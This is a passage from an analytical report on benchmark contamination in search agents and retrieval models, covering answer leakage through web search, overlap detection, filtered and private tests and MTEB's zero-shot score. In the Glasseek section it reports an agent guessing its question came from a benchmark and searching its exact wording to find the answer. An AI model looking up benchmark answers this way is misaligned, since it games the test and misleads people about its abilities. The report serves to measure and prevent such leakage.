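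To check whether the flagged questions were simply easier, Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the whole HLE score would change by only about 0.5 points (0.034 × 15). They argue that small differences still matter on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by 2.2 points.

Checking addresses misses copies on other sites. Han and colleagues therefore also limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, and scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell. Later pages may have leaked answers, but the cut-off also removes legitimate new pages, and it would not remove an old trivia site. It also relies on dates in page metadata, which can be missing. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found search engines' date filters inadequate for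 tests that should use only older information. They recommend stronger safeguards or frozen snapshots of the web.

The rates also depend on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

### Exam questions on the open web

Wang and colleagues had a language model read the retrieved pages, which let them detect leaks on any site. They tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. The agent found the question and its answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, 8% in the medical part of MMLU, 3% in MedQA and 1% in MedXpertQA. MedMCQA and MedQA come from real medical exams, and their questions circulate on flashcard and exam-preparation sites. In a manual check of 160 questions from another set, the language model raised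 no false alarms and caught 83% of the leaks.

Search raised the agent's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%. Leaked answers probably explain only a small part of this gain. The agent answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly, compared with about 85% of the others. If it would also have scored 85% on the leaked questions without the leak, then the leak, which affected 24% of the questions, added about 2.4 points (0.24 × 10) to a gain of almost 15. The effect would be larger if the leaked questions were harder than the rest, which is possible because an agent that is stuck searches longer and opens more pages.

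A high leakage rate can also have almost no effect on the score. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages that contained both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

### Glasseek

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents an open recipe for training search agents and safeguards for testing them. They distinguish "external leakage", in which the agent retrieves answers from the web, from "internal leakage", in which the model memorised information about the benchmark during training. External leakage corresponds to search-time leakage in this report, and internal leakage includes test-item leakage.

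They looked for external leakage in the agents' trajectories, which are the full records of what each agent searched for, opened and wrote. This took two steps:

1. A program flagged search queries and page requests that matched patterns such as "browsecomp" or "huggingface".
2. A language model then checked whether the returned content closely matched the test question. A trajectory counted as leaked only if both checks agreed.

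The safeguards block pages known to host benchmarks, filter out queries and search results that name a benchmark, and restrict access to local files. Pang and colleagues compared five open agents with and without the safeguards on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. They report results by model but do not separate them by harness (the software that runs the agent and its tools).

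| Model | Leakage rate | Leaked questions: without → with safeguards | All questions: without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

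The overall drop is roughly the leakage rate multiplied by the drop on leaked questions. For Agents-A1, that is 0.112 × 45.1 ≈ 5.1 points. Apodex-mini leaked more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lost less, because it could answer most of the leaked questions anyway. The safeguards could also cause some of the drop, since they block GitHub repositories that may contain legitimate evidence.

An agent that finds a benchmark answer through search may not have needed it. One agent guessed that its question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and found a dataset record with the answer, but it had already found the same answer in independent sources. Another read a correction to the official answer on a GitHub issue page, repeated the correction in its reasoning, and was still marked wrong. Other agents found answers in research papers and in the published trajectories of earlier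 agents, which can include all the steps to the solution.

The safeguards also affect how Pang and colleagues' own agent, Glasseeker-9B, compares with the others. It scored 61.6% with the safeguards on, which is below Agents-A1's original score but above Agents-A1's score with safeguards. However, Glasseeker-9B reached 61.6% with up to four restarts when it ran out of turns, and it scored 54.5% on its first attempt. The comparison is fair only if Agents-A1 had the same chances to restart.

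Pang and colleagues looked for internal leakage by giving models the BrowseComp questions without any search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of them, while open models built on a version of Qwen3.5 averaged 1.5%. Pang and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's result to its broad knowledge, and the result does not show that the model had trained on the test. But an agent that can guess the answer may use search only to confirm it, which is not the skill BrowseComp is meant to measure.

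Some developers now correct their published scores for search-time leakage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a better detection method flagged 11 BrowseComp solutions from a test with several cooperating agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by nearly four times as much.

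### Closed collections and FictionalHot

Search-R1 could search only a fixed copy of Wikipedia and could not reach sites that host datasets, so search-time leakage is unlikely to explain its scores. Leakage is a risk again when researchers test on the same benchmarks with live web search, as Song and colleagues did for some of R1-Searcher's results. *ReSeek* lists three more agents, Search-o1, DeepResearcher and ZeroSearch, whose developers used the internet as the source of documents when testing on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and five other benchmarks. The Hugging Face, medical and Glasseek studies did not measure leakage on these seven benchmarks, so its effect there is unknown.

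A fixed collection does not stop a model from answering from memory. FictionalHot, ReSeek's test set about an invented world, is meant to prevent both problems. Its makers built it in four steps:

1. The researchers drew a random 10% of the questions from the seven benchmarks.
2. GPT-5 reworded each question and replaced the real names with invented ones, so that Taylor Swift, for example, became "Lila Starling". The reasoning needed to answer the question was supposed to stay the same.
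3. GPT-5 wrote Wikipedia-style articles about the invented people and things, with new facts that serve as the correct answers.
4. The researchers added these articles to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which the agents search.

The table gives exact match scores for systems built on the same 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The system in the last row uses live Google search instead of the fixed collection.

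| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FictionalHot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 13.4% | 40.8% | 18.3% | 0.1% |
| One search | 34.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 1.2% |
| Search-R1 | 39.3% | 61.0% | 37.0% | 3.4% |
| ReSeek | 46.9% | 64.0% | 38.9% | 6.1% |
| ReSeek with Google | 51.1% | 69.5% | 44.2% | 5.9% |

The 0.1% score without search suggests that memory doesn't help on FictionalHot. *ReSeek* cites the contrast with the 40.8% on TriviaQA as a sign that TriviaQA overlaps with the model's training data. But a model can learn real-world facts from ordinary text without training on any TriviaQA questions.

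The result with Google is harder to explain, because the agent's score hardly changed even though Google's index does not contain the invented articles. An agent that depended on those articles should have scored close to zero. *ReSeek* treats this result as expected, but it suggests either that the agent could still reach the articles or that most of its correct answers came from somewhere else. Two versions of ReSeek trained with a different algorithm scored 38.8% and 29.1% on FictionalHot, while no other version scored above 7.1%, and the paper does not explain these results either. Until someone explains them, FictionalHot is better evidence that the idea is feasible than that one agent reasons better than another.

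Even a flawless invented world would leave out much of what makes real search difficult. Its articles are written to answer the questions, so an agent has little need to compare conflicting sources or notice that a page is out of date. An invented world also can't be used to test how well a system combines search with knowledge from its training.

Inventing the names also does not remove every advantage from training, because the rewritten questions keep the structure of the originals. ReSeek was trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so it had already practised on questions of the same form. The protection against memorised and leaked answers may not last either, because later models can train on the questions and articles once they are public, and web agents can find them.

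## How researchers control for overlap and disclose it

Researchers usually find overlap by comparing the test questions with the training data. The simplest programs look for identical text, while others count shared n-grams or compare question embeddings. People can then read the closest pairs and decide which are real repeats.

### What each detection method misses

The table compares four pairs of questions by the words they share. The first pair comes from Natural Questions and the second from ELI5. The training questions in the last two pairs are invented. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both questions divided by the number that appear in either.

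| Test question | Training question | Relation | Shared five-word sequences | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| who plays max voice in a goofy movie | who does max voice in a goofy movie | Paraphrase | 2 of 4 | 0.78 |
| How is information retained in solid-state memory devices after power is turned off? | How do electronics keep memory after you take all power sources away? | Paraphrase | 0 of 9 | 0.20 |
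| What is the body of water between England and Ireland? | ¿Qué masa de agua hay entre Inglaterra e Irlanda? | Translation | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |
| What is the body of water between England and Ireland? | Which sea surrounds the Isle of Man? | Same answer | 0 of 6 | 0.13 |

A search for identical questions finds none of these pairs. Matching five-word sequences finds the first pair, which LightOn's 13-word filter would miss. Shorter sequences catch more paraphrases but produce more false matches, since many unrelated questions share a phrase such as "what is the name of".

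An embedding model may give the two ELI5 questions similar vectors even though they share only four words. A multilingual model may do the same for the translation. But related questions with different answers can also have similar vectors, so Fröbe and colleagues had annotators check the closest matches to the TREC topics.

Human reviewers can remove such false alarms, but they can't catch repeats that the program didn't flag. They also disagree about what counts as the same question, as the low agreement on ELI5 showed.

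A program can find the last pair by comparing the answers, since both are "Irish Sea". It would miss the Spanish pair if the stored answer were "Mar de Irlanda". Researchers also have to decide whether a shared answer is a problem. Nearly two-thirds of the Natural Questions test questions share an answer with some training question, often one about something else, so removing them all would discard most of the test.

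### A weighted check on questions and answers

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, combined several of these methods. IronLLM is a language model with 654 million parameters, which a team at the Chinese carmaker Xpeng built to run on devices such as robots and cars. They checked its pre-training data as follows:

1. They indexed every five-word sequence in the benchmark questions and used the index to find training documents that share many of them.
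2. They scored each pair of a benchmark item and a training document:

   score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

Both overlaps give rare text more weight than common text. The researchers examined pairs scoring above 0.3 more closely. They counted an item as contaminated if the score was at least 0.8 or the answer overlap alone was at least 0.5. They settled borderline cases by applying rules for each benchmark and reading the cases.

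If every sequence had the same weight, the two questions about *A Goofy Movie* would have a question overlap of 0.5 and an answer overlap of 1. Their score would be 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625. This is below 0.8, but the answer overlap would still flag the pair. A document that contained a whole test question without its answer would score 0.75 and need a closer look. The formula treats a question with its answer as a more serious leak than the question alone.

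Yang and colleagues also compared embeddings, but only for the instruction data they used after pre-training. When a pair had a similarity above 0.8, a language model and then a person checked it. They counted an item as contaminated only if it matched the benchmark in both meaning and what it tested. They ran only the five-word check on the pre-training data, which consists of 6.2 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese or English. That check could have missed a Chinese translation of an English test question.

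They then removed the flagged items and scored IronLLM again on eight benchmarks. The score fell by 1.7 points on GSM8K, rose by 2.3 on MBPP (a set of programming problems), and changed by a point or less on the other six. They concluded that contamination had little effect on their results.

The size of such a change depends on how many items the researchers removed. If f is the share of flagged items, then:

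full score − clean score = f × (accuracy on flagged items − accuracy on the rest)

The 1.7-point drop on GSM8K could mean that IronLLM scored 17 points higher on the flagged problems than on the rest, if 10% were flagged, or 3.4 points higher, if half were. Yang and colleagues report the scores but not the number of problems removed, so readers can't tell which is closer. The rise on MBPP means that IronLLM did worse on the flagged problems than on the others, perhaps because the flagged ones were harder.

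The eight benchmarks also leave out TriviaQA. The base version of IronLLM scored 31.2% on it, the best of the five models in the comparison, but there is no clean score for comparison.

### An audit of a search agent's training data

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents*, took precautions against overlap before checking for it. They trained agents that answer questions about images by searching the web, and they generated the training questions themselves. They chose the starting subjects without consulting any benchmark's questions, answers or lists of subjects, and they blocked Hugging Face and the benchmark projects' websites while gathering material.

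They then compared their three training sets with eight benchmarks, which together contain 2,586 questions and 2,371 images.

| What they compared | Method | Candidates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Questions and answers | Exact match, before and after tidying the text | 0 | 0 |
| Near-duplicate questions | Jaccard similarity of at least 0.70 or 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
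| Identical images | Digital fingerprint of the decoded image | 0 | 0 |
| Near-duplicate images | Fingerprint that tolerates small changes, then manual review | 51 | 0 |

The table separates candidates from confirmed cases. The program raised 51 false alarms for images, which reviewers dismissed, but it flagged no questions, so reviewers had none to check. If Huang and colleagues compared individual words, a cut-off of 0.70 would catch the two questions about *A Goofy Movie* (0.78) but not the ELI5 pair (0.20). The audit is therefore good evidence against copied or lightly edited questions, but much weaker evidence against paraphrases. An embedding search followed by human review would have provided stronger evidence about paraphrases.

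The audit also covers only the data that Huang and colleagues added. Their agents started from Qwen3-VL, and the table would not show benchmark questions that were in Qwen3-VL's own training data.

Researchers can estimate how much overlap a search program misses by planting repeats. They could paraphrase and translate 100 test questions, add these to the training examples and count how many the program finds. If the program finds no other candidates, that is stronger evidence against overlap if it found 95 of the planted questions than if it found 20.

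### What GopherCite's filters cost

Researchers can remove known overlapping questions from the test. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) did this in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* for GopherCite, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model that answers questions with quotes from web pages. GopherCite was trained on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and ELI5, so its training data could have included paraphrases of many test questions.

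Menick and colleagues started from the validation split of Natural Questions. They removed a question if the question itself, its answer or the Wikipedia page behind it also occurred in the training set. This is stricter than the "no overlap" group of Lewis and colleagues, which can include new questions about pages that occur in the training set. They also required each question to have both a short and a long answer. This left 307 questions, compared with 3,610 in the usual open-domain test, which comes from the same split.

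Paid raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the accompanying quote supported it. Because raters could skip questions, Menick and colleagues reported results only for the 115 questions on which every system had a rating. The best version of GopherCite met both criteria on 80.0% of them, compared with 83.5% for the answers and evidence from the dataset's own annotators and 58.3% for those from FiD.

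A smaller test gives a less certain score. If p is the share of answers that pass and n is the number of questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 80% on 307 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 307) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points either way. The margin is widest when the score is 50%.

| Questions | Margin at a score of 80% | Margin at a score of 50% |
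|---|---|---|
| 3,610 (usual test) | ±1.3 points | ±1.6 points |
| 307 (after filtering) | ±4.5 points | ±5.6 points |
| 115 (rated for every system) | ±7.3 points | ±9.1 points |

Menick and colleagues reported a margin of 6.1 points for the 80.0% score, using 90% confidence. On 115 questions, the 3.5-point gap between GopherCite and the human annotators could easily be chance, but GopherCite's lead of nearly 22 points over FiD is too large for that. Even when it used only Wikipedia, as FiD did, GopherCite scored 74.8%.

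Filtering therefore works well for checking large differences but poorly for small ones. Researchers would need about 1,540 questions to reduce the margin of error to 2 points at a score of 80%. Besides being more novel, the questions that remain after filtering tend to have rarer answers and draw on less popular pages than the original test, since common answers and popular pages are more likely to occur in the training set.

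For ELI5, Menick and colleagues dropped questions whose top search results linked to the Reddit forum they came from. GopherCite could otherwise have repeated the human answer its own was compared with. They also kept only questions whose top-rated Reddit answer contained a link, and removed those with very long or very short answers. They sampled 150 of the remaining questions and reported results on 121, on which GopherCite scored 66.9%.

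Menick and colleagues noted that these filters left clearer questions and better human answers than average, so the result does not estimate GopherCite's score on ELI5 as a whole. The filters dealt with answers that GopherCite could find during the test, but not with those it might have learned in training, and none of them removed paraphrases of ELI5 training questions.

Researchers can also keep the full test and report scores on repeated and new questions separately, retrain part of the system without the target dataset, switch off an exposed tool, adjust the score for leaked items, or filter the agent's web searches.

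### Fresh, time-split and private tests

When too few clean questions are left, researchers can write new ones. If they write them after every part of a system is finished, no part can have trained on the exact questions. FictionalHot also makes the facts new by using an invented world. But new questions can still repeat old ones in meaning. Someone writing film trivia may ask who voices Max without knowing that Natural Questions contains the same question. Researchers therefore need to check new tests for paraphrases too. The new questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so a lower score on them does not by itself show overlap.

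A time-split test uses questions that appeared after the training data was collected. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, records the release date of each contest problem, so evaluators can limit a model's test to problems newer than its training data. For a question answering system, the questions must be newer than the training data of every part. Suppose the language model's training data ends in January, the reranker's in March and the retriever's in June. Questions from April are newer than the first two datasets but may be in the retriever's, so the test should use questions from July onward.

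Splitting questions by date is easier than searching trillions of words for overlap, and it works even if the developer keeps the training data private, as long as the stated dates are right. It works better for contest problems than for search queries, because many of the questions people type into a search engine in July were also asked in May. A time split can also mark down a closed-book model for not knowing about events after its training ended, such as who won an election, however well it answers questions in general.

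Some benchmarks keep test questions private. Hugging Face publishes only descriptive statistics and a few samples for the private part of RTEB, so developers can't train on the rest or keep adjusting a model to it.

Keeping test questions private requires extra work and trust. stephantul notes that developers have to hand over their models for testing and that updating such a leaderboard takes substantial effort. Outsiders can't inspect the questions for errors or overlap with public data. If a company offers its model only over the internet, the maintainers must also send the private questions to the company's servers. MTEB still invites developers to request private results for RTEB, although it has temporarily removed those scores from the leaderboard.

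These designs protect against different problems, and a benchmark can combine them. New questions stay useful longer if they are kept private, and a time split lets researchers reuse public questions instead of writing new ones. A model trained on similar questions still has an advantage, even when the test questions are private or recent.

### MTEB's zero-shot score

Instead of changing the test, developers can disclose what their models trained on. MTEB turns such declarations into a number. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, who help run the benchmark, define the zero-shot score z as:

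z = 1 − n_train / n_total

Here n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark, and n_train is the number of those datasets the model was trained on. A model trained on 2 of 40 datasets scores 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, or 95%.

Chung and colleagues cite e5-mistral-7b-instruct, an embedding model with a 95% zero-shot score on the second English version of MTEB. Enevoldsen and colleagues report that this version has 41 tasks, so the score corresponds to training on two of them (1 − 2/41 ≈ 0.951). Chung and colleagues take the model's good results on the other tasks as a sign of strong generalisation. On the older English version, however, they found that the top-ranked models had trained on many of its datasets.

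The zero-shot score mainly indicates a model's exposure to a benchmark's training split, which Chung and colleagues distinguish from leakage of test items. They call the score a coarse estimate of how familiar a benchmark is to a model.

### The dispute over hiding models

The maintainers first used the declarations to decide which models visitors would see. In January 2025, *Zero shot* (x-tabdeveloping, 2025) proposed code to add a zero-shot filter to the leaderboard. The discussion turned to models whose developers had not disclosed their training data, including many commercial models.

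The contributor orionw wanted to remove these models from the default view. orionw thought showing them would continue to reward developers for keeping their data hidden, and saw a chance to change companies' behavior because so many of them cared about their leaderboard rank.

Kenneth Enevoldsen, one of the maintainers, preferred to show the models with a warning sign. He feared that a strict filter would leave most benchmarks nearly empty, and that visitors who could not find OpenAI's models would switch to the unfiltered list or to another leaderboard. He said he would happily recommend a commercial model with undisclosed data to a friend, but probably not one fine-tuned on the benchmark's training data.

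A third contributor, lukemerrick, who had helped build the Arctic embedding models, was frustrated that models trained on nearly half of a benchmark's datasets topped the ranking, since nobody could tell whether they were better or just overfitted. His team had compared models on MIRACL, a multilingual benchmark, and on the less familiar CLEF. Some models that did well on MIRACL were much less competitive on CLEF, which they had not trained on. He suggested a separate zero-shot benchmark, but thought keeping the test data private was the most reliable remedy.

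The maintainers chose the warning sign. By default, the leaderboard showed models with a zero-shot score of 100% and models with undisclosed training data, and hid models with any declared training on the benchmark. The table shows how three invented models would fare under each policy on a benchmark of 40 datasets.

| Developer's declaration | Hide undisclosed models | Flag undisclosed models (first default) | Show every model with its score |
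|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on none of the datasets | Shown | Shown | Shown, 100% |
| Trained on 2 of the datasets | Hidden | Hidden | Shown, 95% |
| Training data undisclosed | Hidden | Shown with a warning | Shown, score unknown |

Under the first default, the developer in the second row could have put the model back on the page by withdrawing the declaration. Chung and colleagues report community complaints that the filter punished honesty by hiding strong models whose developers had disclosed their data. Orionw's stricter policy would have removed the advantage of not disclosing data, but it would still have treated a model trained on two datasets like one trained on all 40.

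The maintainers replaced the filter with an approach that Chung and colleagues describe as more granular, which gives visitors information about exposure and lets them judge the results themselves. The leaderboard has since had a technical overhaul. According to Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard*, visitors to the new version can see whether a model trained on the benchmark's data or was tested zero-shot, inspect the datasets, and compare chosen models directly.

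Showing the score removes the worst incentive, although a developer may still prefer "unknown" to a low percentage. In the January discussion, orionw suggested that companies that won't publish their training data could certify that they had not trained on a particular benchmark, without disclosing anything else. Enevoldsen agreed that a list of datasets on which a model is zero-shot would be easier to obtain. The list would reveal little, except that the company had probably used the datasets missing from it.

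Developers can also report results for a second version of a model, trained on less data. Lukemerrick praised Google's paper on its Gecko embedding model for reporting a "zero shot" variant alongside the main one. Unlike a declaration, the two sets of results show how much the additional training data helps on each test.

### What the zero-shot score leaves out

The formula counts datasets, not examples, so a model trained on 100 questions from HotpotQA loses as much as one trained on all 90,564. Developers can record in the metadata which split they used, and the maintainers' own example is a model trained on the test split of ArguAna. But the formula gives test and training splits the same weight. Enevoldsen had already remarked in January that the proposed categories did not cover models trained on test data.

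A high zero-shot percentage, meaning the share of a benchmark's datasets that a model wasn't trained on, can still usefully limit how much overlap could have raised the model's average score. Suppose a model is trained on 2 of 40 datasets, so its zero-shot percentage is 95%, and this raises its scores on those two by 20 points each. The benchmark average rises by 2 × 20 / 40 = 1 point, plus any gain on the other datasets. That can change the order of closely matched models but can't make a weak model look strong. The 95% figure is no reason to trust the scores on the two datasets used in training.

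The score also depends on which datasets the benchmark contains. A retriever trained on MS MARCO and Natural Questions can still have a score of 100% on the second English version of MTEB, which includes neither. Someone who chose this retriever for a zero-shot test on Natural Questions because of that score would be testing a model that was trained on that dataset.

Near-duplicates are harder to count. Maintainers can list similar datasets, such as FEVER and Climate-FEVER, as related and count both. They can't do this for paraphrases scattered through a search log, because those paraphrases don't belong to a named dataset.

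Models can also inherit exposure to benchmark data from other models. The metadata that Chung and colleagues describe has a field for the base model, so the maintainers can count the base model's datasets if its own record is complete, but it has no field for a teacher model used in distillation. MongoDB says its distillation method produces small embedding models that keep up to 97% of their teacher's performance. One of them learned from a member of Snowflake's Arctic family, and Snowflake trained its Arctic model on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER. A student that learned only from such a teacher's vectors for unrelated text could truthfully declare no benchmark datasets, even though its teacher had trained on three. The 97% figure is for performance in general, so it does not measure how much of the teacher's advantage on those three datasets a student would keep.

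All of this depends on what developers report. They may leave out a dataset by mistake, or not know that a large web collection they trained on contains one. Other people can check submissions before the maintainers accept them, and MTEB's documentation includes a guide to reporting contamination in a model. Such checks work best when the training data is public, because outsiders can do little more with a closed model than notice a suspiciously high result.

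### A disclosure for a whole system

MTEB's score describes one embedding model, but a complete disclosure for a question answering system lists every trained part, including any teacher models. The following example is for an invented system that scores 46% exact match on the Natural Questions test split.

| Part | Training data | Exposure to Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes the answer | Web text and instruction data, not published | Unknown |
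| Query generator | TriviaQA and HotpotQA training splits | Task exposure; no check for paraphrases of the test questions |
| Retriever | Web text pairs, MS MARCO and the Natural Questions training split | Training-split exposure |
| Reranker | MS MARCO, with scores from a teacher | Inherited from the teacher |
| Reranker's teacher | MS MARCO and the Natural Questions training split | Training-split exposure |
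| Verifier | Fact-checking data written for this system | None found by five-word matching, embedding search and human review |
| Prompt | No worked examples | None |
| Settings | Number of passages chosen on the development split | Labelled development questions |
| Text collection | Fixed copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 | No access to copies of the benchmark on the web |

If the table left out the reranker's teacher, the retriever would appear to be the only trained part connected to the training split. A team that replaced the retriever would then wrongly believe it had removed the exposure. The language model's entry is "unknown" rather than "none" because nobody outside the company that built it can check.

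The team could put a short disclosure next to the score: "The system scored 46% exact match when prompted without examples. The retriever and the reranker's teacher were trained on the Natural Questions training split, and we chose settings on its development split. We don't know how much of Natural Questions the language model saw in training." It could also report separate scores for repeated and new questions, with margins of error. Of the 1,000 questions that Lewis and colleagues annotated, about 325 repeat a training question. If the system scored 60% on those and 39% on the other 675, the margins would be about 5 and 4 percentage points.
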